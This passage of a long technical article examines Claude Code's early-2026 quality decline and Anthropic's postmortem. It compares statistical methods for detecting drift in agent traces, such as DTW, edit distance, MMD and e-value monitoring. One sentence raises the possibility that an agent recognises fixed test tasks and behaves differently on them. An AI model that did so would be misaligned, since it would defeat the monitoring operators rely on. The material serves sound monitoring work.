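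Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April that hiding the text affects only the display, not the thinking. He added that saved transcripts would no longer contain the text, and that this had probably influenced the analysis. He attributed the earlier fall to two changes. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to use "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. On 3 March, the default effort level, which sets how much work the model puts into a request, dropped to medium.

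Missing text doesn't explain the fall by late February, because the text was still visible then. The objection is stronger for the March estimates, because outsiders could no longer check whether signatures still matched the length of the thinking. But the audit's main claim also has a problem, because the hiding cannot have caused most of the change. Thinking and reads per edit had both fallen sharply before Anthropic hid any of the text.

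Of the two changes Cherny named, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the regression in February. It was released with a new model, so their effects can't be separated using the logs. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, Vanik objected that thinking had stayed shallow even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If that was true of most of the sessions, neither setting explains the audit's results, but the audit doesn't break down its figures by setting.

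Cherny later read five transcripts from another user and found a different problem. Every request had used high effort, but the turns in which the model invented facts contained no reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results.

### Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All three changes were in the harness and related settings, and they did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

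The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic dates from 4 March to 7 April. It had lowered the setting because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. Internal evaluations had detected slightly lower intelligence, along with much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this acceptable, underestimating how much the lower intelligence would matter to users.

The second was a bug, present from 26 March to 10 April. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete older thinking once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted older thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

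The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

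The third change, in force from 16 to 20 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means that the share of solved tasks fell from 70% to 67%, an ordinary comparison needs about 5,000 attempts with each version to detect it nine times in ten. (Anthropic does not give the actual shares, and running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number.)

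Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A popular product also gets complaints about quality every week, and users seldom include a comparison with the same task a month earlier.

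### How much of the audit the postmortem supports

The postmortem confirms that quality had fallen and that the causes were on Anthropic's side. It is also consistent with part of the decline that the audit found in March. Reads per edit were 2.8 and 3.2 in the last two weeks of February, and 2.2 and 1.7 in the two weeks from 9 March, after Anthropic had lowered the default effort level. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort controls how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, so one would expect the ratio to fall. But the new default would not have affected sessions that Vanik had set to maximum effort, and the March figures also include the larger workload.

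The biggest fall in reads per edit, from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the next, came more than two weeks before the earliest change in the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes. It is right about the symptoms, but most of the dates don't match. The audit's logs end on 1 April, so they cover less than a week of the idle-session bug and none of the text cap. The new model, adaptive thinking and the team's own workload could each explain the February fall, but the public evidence doesn't show which of them caused it.

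The audit also suggested that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to the load on its servers. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it found nothing wrong in the systems that run them. The audit's evidence for rationing is weak. After Anthropic hid the thinking text, the median signature length in the hour of the day when it was highest was 8.8 times that in the hour when it was lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the highest hour had only 13 blocks of thinking and the next highest only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before the text was hidden.

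The audit's claim about cost is only partly supported. The idle-session bug stopped Claude Code from reusing cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster, but this explanation covers only the period from 26 March. The audit also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model from February to March, which is hard to believe because its February count is probably incomplete. The cost table has only 1,498 requests for all of February, while the first two weeks of the baseline contain about 16,000 tool calls, and in March there were between one and two tool calls per request.

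### What each method would probably have shown

We infer from how the methods work, not from measurements, which of the three changes would have stood out in a comparison of logs. We assume that Anthropic's account of the changes is correct.

**Lower effort.** According to Anthropic's documentation, lower effort means fewer and terser tool calls. Whether free warping over tool names detects this depends on how the calls are arranged. Both of the later runs below have two reads per edit:

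```
earlier run:  R R R R R R E
fewer reads:  R R E
more edits:   R R E R R E R R E
```

For the run with fewer reads, the DTW distance from the earlier run is again 0 and the edit distance is 4. For the run with more edits, both distances are 2, because two of the edits come between reads and have nothing to match. GAK detects both changes, and the number of reads per edit falls from 6 to 2 in both cases.

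Free warping might have detected some of what the audit found, because the share of edits rose so much. It would also have detected the switch from edits to full rewrites, though that adds only about one rewrite per hundred calls. A skipped test at the end of a run would add 1 to the distance. Free warping would miss an agent that goes through the same stages but does less in each, which is a plausible effect of lower effort.

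Less thinking can make runs longer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) switched thinking off for an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three harnesses. The median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126 in Claude Code and from 56 to 78.5 in OpenCode, but fell in mini-SWE-agent. Switching thinking off is a more drastic change than lowering effort to medium, and the model is different, but an alarm that responds only to shorter runs could still miss the drift. GAK and edit distance would help here because they respond to both longer and shorter runs. For the same reason, the team's larger workload in March could have triggered them.

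**The idle-session bug.** Free warping hides consecutive repeats of the same call, but DTW still picks up odd tool choices and repeated cycles of calls. Edit distance and GAK pick up all three, and counting repeated calls or calls to each tool would show most of them.

The bug is harder to detect when the sessions it affects are pooled with those it doesn't. Suppose it raises the number of repeated calls by one standard deviation in the affected sessions. An operator who compares only those sessions with similar ones from before the bug needs about 21 from each period to detect the rise nine times in ten. If a tenth of sessions go idle and the operator pools all sessions, the average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the comparison needs about 2,100 sessions from each period. If the operator first separates the sessions by idle time, about 210 from each period are enough,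 because they include the 21 idle sessions needed.

Logs have timestamps, so the gaps are easy to find once someone thinks to look for them. How much this helps depends on the user. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 stale sessions open when the postmortem appeared, and he estimated in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones. Pooling would do much less harm for a user like him.

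In hindsight, the best signal of this bug was probably the share of input tokens that came from the cache, rather than anything in the tool calls. Requests that lost their thinking also missed the cache, so this share should have dropped after each long gap and stayed lower. A chart of the share by time since the last gap might have shown the bug within days, but an operator who only tracked tool use would not have had that chart.

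The instruction capped the length of the text the model wrote between tool calls, so the sequence of tool names may have stayed the same. In that case, a method that compares only tool names would find no change, however it handles warping. But the texts should have become shorter immediately. An operator could detect this by counting the messages longer than 25 words, or by applying DTW to the series of message lengths, because warping cannot remove an overall drop in length.

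Anthropic introduced the cap on the same day as Opus 4.7, which it describes as more verbose than the previous model. For users who switched models, the new model's verbosity could have partly offset the cap's effect on text length. Looking at Opus 4.6 alone would avoid this problem, because the cap applied to that model too. The cap also lasted only four days, so a monthly monitoring window would have mixed those days with weeks of ordinary text.

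| Change | Free warping on tool names | Edit distance or GAK on tool names | Tool counts | Numbers recorded at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Misses fewer reads in a row, registers missing stages | Registers it | Register it | Probably fewer output tokens per call |
| Thinking deleted after an idle hour | Misses repeated calls, registers odd tools | Registers it, but diluted | Register it, but diluted | Lower share of cached tokens |
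| Cap on text length | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Shorter texts |

"Registers" here means only that the expected value changes. Whether an alarm would have gone off depends on the alarm threshold and how much unchanged runs vary, and nobody has published either for these logs.

The table is also based on the assumption that there were no changes other than these three. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, so any comparison over a few weeks would have covered many releases. A detector could have correctly flagged a change in behaviour but attributed it to the wrong release.

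### A case with better controls

An experiment on another coding agent avoids several of these problems. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model and the same 50 programming tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every example of lower quality in the paper had passed the project's automated checks, much as the idle-session bug passed Anthropic's.

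Changes to the code that manages the model's context were among those most often associated with lower quality, and the idle-session bug was also a context-management fault. With the model and tasks fixed, a count of tool calls would have shown that runs were taking more work, which the success rate did not show. Free warping might have missed this increase if most of the extra calls were repeats.

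Ben Sghaier and colleagues have published the 35 versions with their scripts and raw results, so someone could use two neighbouring releases to compare DTW with simpler measures, a comparison that is still missing. The data would come from a benchmark rather than production traffic, but the date and content of the change would be known, and the workload would stay the same throughout.

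## Telling drift from ordinary variation

Anthropic had difficulty separating complaints from normal variation, and the same problem applies to distances between traces. A distance of 0.2 between a run from today and one from last month means little without knowing how much runs differ when the agent hasn't drifted.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gives a baseline for ordinary variation, measured in edit distance. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The distance between two runs of one model on one task, divided by the length of the longer run, averaged 0.13. The average was 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 0.09 for scheduling tasks and 0.21 for vague requests, so a single drift threshold would be too strict for some kinds of task and too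 loose for others. The conditions were also easy, since even the tasks rated hard took only three tool calls on average.

Longer tasks tend to vary more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. The most consistent model took 2.3 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and the least consistent took 4.2. On 50 programming tasks, the standard deviation of the number of steps was 18% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B.

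This affects which distance to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 53 steps on average, so two of its runs on one task would typically differ in length by about ten steps. The edit distance between them is at least that difference, whatever the steps contain. Free warping removes this noise only if the extra steps are mostly repeats, and Mehta did not measure whether they are.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, reduces the variation but seldom removes it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 traces from three models, each run in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical rounds, and temperature zero did not narrow the gap. For one model,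 temperature zero moved the typical first difference between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The two runs then searched different places, and only one fixed the bug.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports tests of 15 models, each run five times per task. The mix of actions was much more stable between runs than the sequence of actions, a pattern described in the paper as "what but not when". The sequence score uses edit distance, which also counts repeats. For example, `R R R R R R E` and `R R E` both read first and then edit, but the paper's formulas give them a similarity of 0.96 for the mix of actions and 0.43 for sequence. The low sequence scores could therefore come from differences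 in repetition, which free warping ignores, as well as from differences in order. If so, distances based on free warping would vary less between runs than these scores suggest, and fewer runs would be needed to detect the same change.

### Several valid ways to do a task

Some of this variation is harmless because most tasks have more than one good solution. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* lists three ways two correct runs can differ. The agent may do independent reads in a different order, split work into more or fewer calls, or reach the same final state through different API calls. Free warping compensates for only some of these differences.

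An operator therefore needs a set of baseline runs for each task. If the agent takes a certain route in 10% of its runs, a set of 10 will miss that route 35% of the time, and a set of 30 will miss it 4% of the time.

There are three main ways to compare a new run with a collection of baseline runs. The most tolerant uses the distance to the nearest baseline run. It is good at finding runs unlike any in the baseline, but it misses changes in how often the agent takes each of its usual routes. The nearest distance also shrinks as the baseline grows, so the threshold has to be set using the same number of baseline runs as the comparison.

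The average distance to all baseline runs is steadier than the nearest-run distance, but it gives a high score to any valid route that is rare, and it can miss the same changes. A population test can detect them, but it is weak when only a few runs change. The squared MMD grows with the square of the share of runs that switch routes, so it is a hundred times smaller when 5% of runs switch than when 50% do. An operator can reasonably use a population test to raise the alarm and the nearest-run distance to choose which traces to read.

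A population test can also work without a kernel. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new items, minus the average distance among the old items, minus the average distance among the new ones. With DTW as the distance, the agent that stopped reproducing bugs scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and an unchanged agent scores 0. Because DTW isn't a proper distance, the score can also fall below zero, as in the earlier example with the runs `A`, `B` and `BBB`, where it is −0.5.

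### A procedure for setting the alarm

The following steps work with any of the distances between traces.

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks, or sort production requests into groups of similar ones. Compare runs only within a task or group.
2. Run the unchanged agent several times on each task, preferably on different days, and compare some of these runs with the others. The result is the noise floor. Each side should have as many runs as it will have in the real check.
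3. For each task, calculate the energy distance or the squared MMD between the baseline runs and the new runs. Average the results over tasks, with the same weight for each task in every check.
4. Run the permutation test, but shuffle the labels "old" and "new" only within each task. The value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed is the threshold for a single check.
5. To estimate how precisely the data measure the size of the change, draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat.
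6. Make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of checks.

*AgentProv* (2026) audits whether companies that resell access to a model supply the model they advertise, and it uses the shuffle in step 4. It sends the two services being compared the same templated questions about which tool to use. It then shuffles the labels only among answers to the same template, so a difference between templates can't be mistaken for a difference between services.

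Step 5 uses whole tasks because runs of the same task resemble one another. Suppose a check covers 20 tasks with ten runs each, and half of the variance in the results lies between tasks. The 200 runs then measure the average about as precisely as 36 independent runs would. Drawing single runs at random would ignore this and make the estimate look far too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for the same reason, since it asks most of its questions in six wordings. It also follows each finding of "no change" with the largest change the data can't rule out, which is good practice for any monitoring.

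Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, use a formula instead of shuffling. They calculate the squared MMD for each task and divide the average by its standard error across tasks. With many tasks, the result should exceed 1.64 about 5% of the time if the agent hasn't changed. Their proof makes the unrealistic assumption that all tasks produce the same distribution of traces, but this matters little for false alarms because each task's estimate still averages zero when the agent hasn't changed.

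A properly calibrated threshold can also show that a monitor is nearly useless. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set its thresholds on 2,000 shuffled copies of the data and checked them on another 2,000. In a replay of sessions with a known switch, the best configuration detected the switch 6.7% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In another experiment, the dialogues meant to serve as a stable baseline got worse on their own, so for one measure most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

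### A false alarm from a change in tasks

An example with invented numbers shows why the first step matters. An agent repairs bugs and answers questions about code. The average distance is 0.20 between two repair runs, 0.10 between two answer runs, and 0.70 between a repair run and an answer run. In the baseline month, 80% of requests are for repairs. The operator compares every new run with all baseline runs, regardless of task type, and sets the alarm at 0.40.

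The average distance from the baseline is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30 for a repair and 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58 for an answer. The overall average depends on the proportion of repairs to answers.

| Period | Share of repairs | Distance from all baseline runs | Repairs against repairs | Answers against answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First week, same agent | 40% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
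| Second week, changed agent | 100% | 0.36 | 0.27 | no requests |

In the first week, users ask more questions. The average rises to 0.47 and sets off the alarm, although the agent works exactly as before. A population test that pools the tasks also gives a false alarm, with an energy distance of 0.18 instead of 0. The matched comparisons don't change. In the second week, the agent has changed how it repairs bugs, but all requests are for repairs, and the two effects cancel, so only the matched comparison shows the drift.

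Matching tasks by group could still produce a false alarm if the bugs within a group become harder. The task's environment has to match as well. Raj and colleagues moved bug reports from the prompt into a simulated issue tracker, which the agent had to query. The coding agent OpenHands, running the model Kimi K2, still used a similar mix of tools (0.93 similarity), but its sequences were much less similar (0.55), and it solved just 25% of the tasks. An operator who changed where bug reports are stored could easily mistake the effect for drift in the model.

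A fixed set of test tasks avoids both problems but costs money to run. It may also miss drift if the agent recognises the tests and behaves differently on them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checked its results for this behaviour and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out.

### Checking every day

An operator who tests every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the checks are independent. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of checks, so each daily *p*-value has to fall below 0.0017. This works, but it ignores evidence that builds up slowly, and the operator has to decide in advance how long to monitor.

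Leshin and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One formula for converting a *p*-value into an e-value is 1/(2√*p*), which turns 0.01 into 5 and 0.25 into 1. The operator multiplies the e-values together day by day and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. Two days with *p* = 0.01 would be enough, since 5 × 5 = 25. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

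The guarantee requires each day's *p*-value to be valid whatever happened on the days before. This requirement fails if every check uses the same small baseline, because a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance makes every later day look different. A large baseline reduces the problem, and fresh baseline runs for each check would avoid it.

Leshin and colleagues tested their monitor on models they hosted themselves. Each check sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and adds up the energy distances for the individual prompts. They changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, the numerical precision and the temperature, one at a time. The monitor raised an alarm at the next hourly check for every change except lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect. This is good evidence for matching by task and accumulating evidence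 over time, but the monitor compares short answers, and running an agent 800 times for every check would take far more compute.

### A change is not always harm

In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it doesn't show that anyone's results got worse. *RADE* treats a difference between versions as a list of requests to inspect, which is a sensible way to treat a trace distance too.

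To find out whether the agent got worse, the operator has to score outcomes. The standard test for answers scored as right or wrong is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks that one version solved and the other failed. If the new version fails 30 tasks that the old one solved and solves 12 that the old one failed, it has probably got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a permutation test when graded scores are available. In a synthetic example with a small loss of quality, the *p*-value was 0.007 with the full scores and 0.07 when they were reduced to right or wrong.

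Large changes in behaviour may not be the harmful ones. Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) tested whether a similar link holds for single answers. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. On six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, they found answers that were right before the update and wrong after it, then tested which signals could identify these answers without checking whether they were correct.

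One signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others measured how much the update had changed the model on that question. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. The table shows the chance that a signal ranks a newly wrong answer above another answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the five updates.

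| Benchmark | Confidence, if the old answer is known to be right | Confidence, if it isn't known | Likelihood drift, if it isn't known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 | not applicable |
| GSM8K (easier mathematics) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 | 0.52–0.76 |
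| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.51–0.72 |

The best signal varied by task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while measures of change most often added useful information on programming and harder mathematics. Combining several measures of change rarely improved on the best one. An operator usually doesn't know which old answers were right, and without that knowledge the signals were mostly weak.

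Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. They did not test agents or distances between traces, so a trace distance might do better. But their results are a reason not to assume that the runs furthest from the baseline got worse.

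Deviation from other runs can be a sign of trouble even when nothing has been updated. In Mehta's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, models succeeded 90% of the time on tasks where their tool sequences were most alike and 61% of the time on the others. Task difficulty may explain much of this gap, since hard tasks lead to both more failures and more varied runs. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied runs and failure weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

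### An experiment that would compare the methods

Public traces are good enough to compare the methods fairly. Bjarnason and colleagues' collection is the best starting point because it has ten runs of every task in each set-up. A researcher would draw 50 tasks, split each task's ten runs at random into five "old" and five "new", and insert a known change into some of the new runs. Each change below should favour some methods over others.

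| Change | How to insert it | What the mathematics predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra repetition | Repeat one read several times in a row | Free warping on tool names misses it, while edit distance, GAK and counts register it |
| Skipped check | Delete the tests after the last edit | All of these methods register it |
| Swapped order | Move the final test before the last edit | Tool counts miss it, while DTW, edit distance and GAK register it |
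| Slower pace | Multiply every tool's duration by 1.5 | Tool names don't show it, and average duration should do best |
| Rare harmful step | Add a file deletion to 1% of runs | Average distances barely move, and a rule against deletions should do best |

The researcher would set each method's threshold on 2,000 splits with no inserted change, then check it on 2,000 new splits, enough to measure a 5% false alarm rate to within about one percentage point. The researcher should tune settings such as the penalty for stretching on a separate group of tasks. The main result for each method would be the smallest share of changed runs at which it detects the change 90% of the time.

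Inserted changes are artificial because the rest of the trace stays the same. A real agent that skipped a test would also miss the error message and act differently afterwards. The same collection allows a more realistic second stage. One of its models, DeepSWE-preview, is a fine-tuned version of another, Qwen3-32B, so replacing one with the other imitates a model update with the same harness and tasks. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero in one harness. That change of setting can't be detected from the success rate, but a trace distance might detect it. The successive Qwen Code releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested could provide real changes of harness.

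### Data and computing cost

Testing on other collections could show whether the results hold for different agents. SyFI TraceLab is the most realistic of them because it comes from developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex.

| Source | Size | Main gaps for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 60,000 runs, ten per task and set-up | Only programming, and no shortening of long histories |
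| *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* | 1,140 runs, ten per task and model | Very short runs with simulated tools |
| Zhao and colleagues | 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks | Mixed sources, not collected to measure repeated runs of one task |
| SyFI TraceLab | 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls from 52 users | No text, commands or file names, so tasks can't be matched |

The TraceLab sessions run from September 2025 to July 2026, which includes all three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. The data include cached token counts, so someone could look for the fall in the cached share that the idle-session bug should have caused. The listed fields don't include the Claude Code version, so users who updated late would blur the result.

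Researchers would also have to decide how much detail to keep. Raj and colleagues clustered agent runs with GAK and concluded that such comparisons need more than the tool's name, for example the content of a command. The first two collections in the table would allow comparisons at that level of detail.

The alignments would take little computation. Runs in the collection of Bjarnason and colleagues average about 31 tool calls. Comparing all ten runs of each of 500 tasks takes 22,500 alignments and a little over 20 million table cells, or somewhat more because long runs add disproportionately many cells. A compiled program can do this in about a second. Without matching by task, the same 5,000 runs would need 12.5 million alignments, over 500 times as many. Using embeddings of 768 numbers multiplies the work per cell by several hundred, which is still manageable for matched runs.

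Very long sequences are a bigger problem. Aligning two runs of 500 steps requires 250,000 cells. Aligning tokens instead of steps would be impractical, since these runs average about 426,000 tokens and each pair would require about 180 billion cells. Generating new runs still takes the most compute. The 60,000 existing runs used 25.58 billion tokens.
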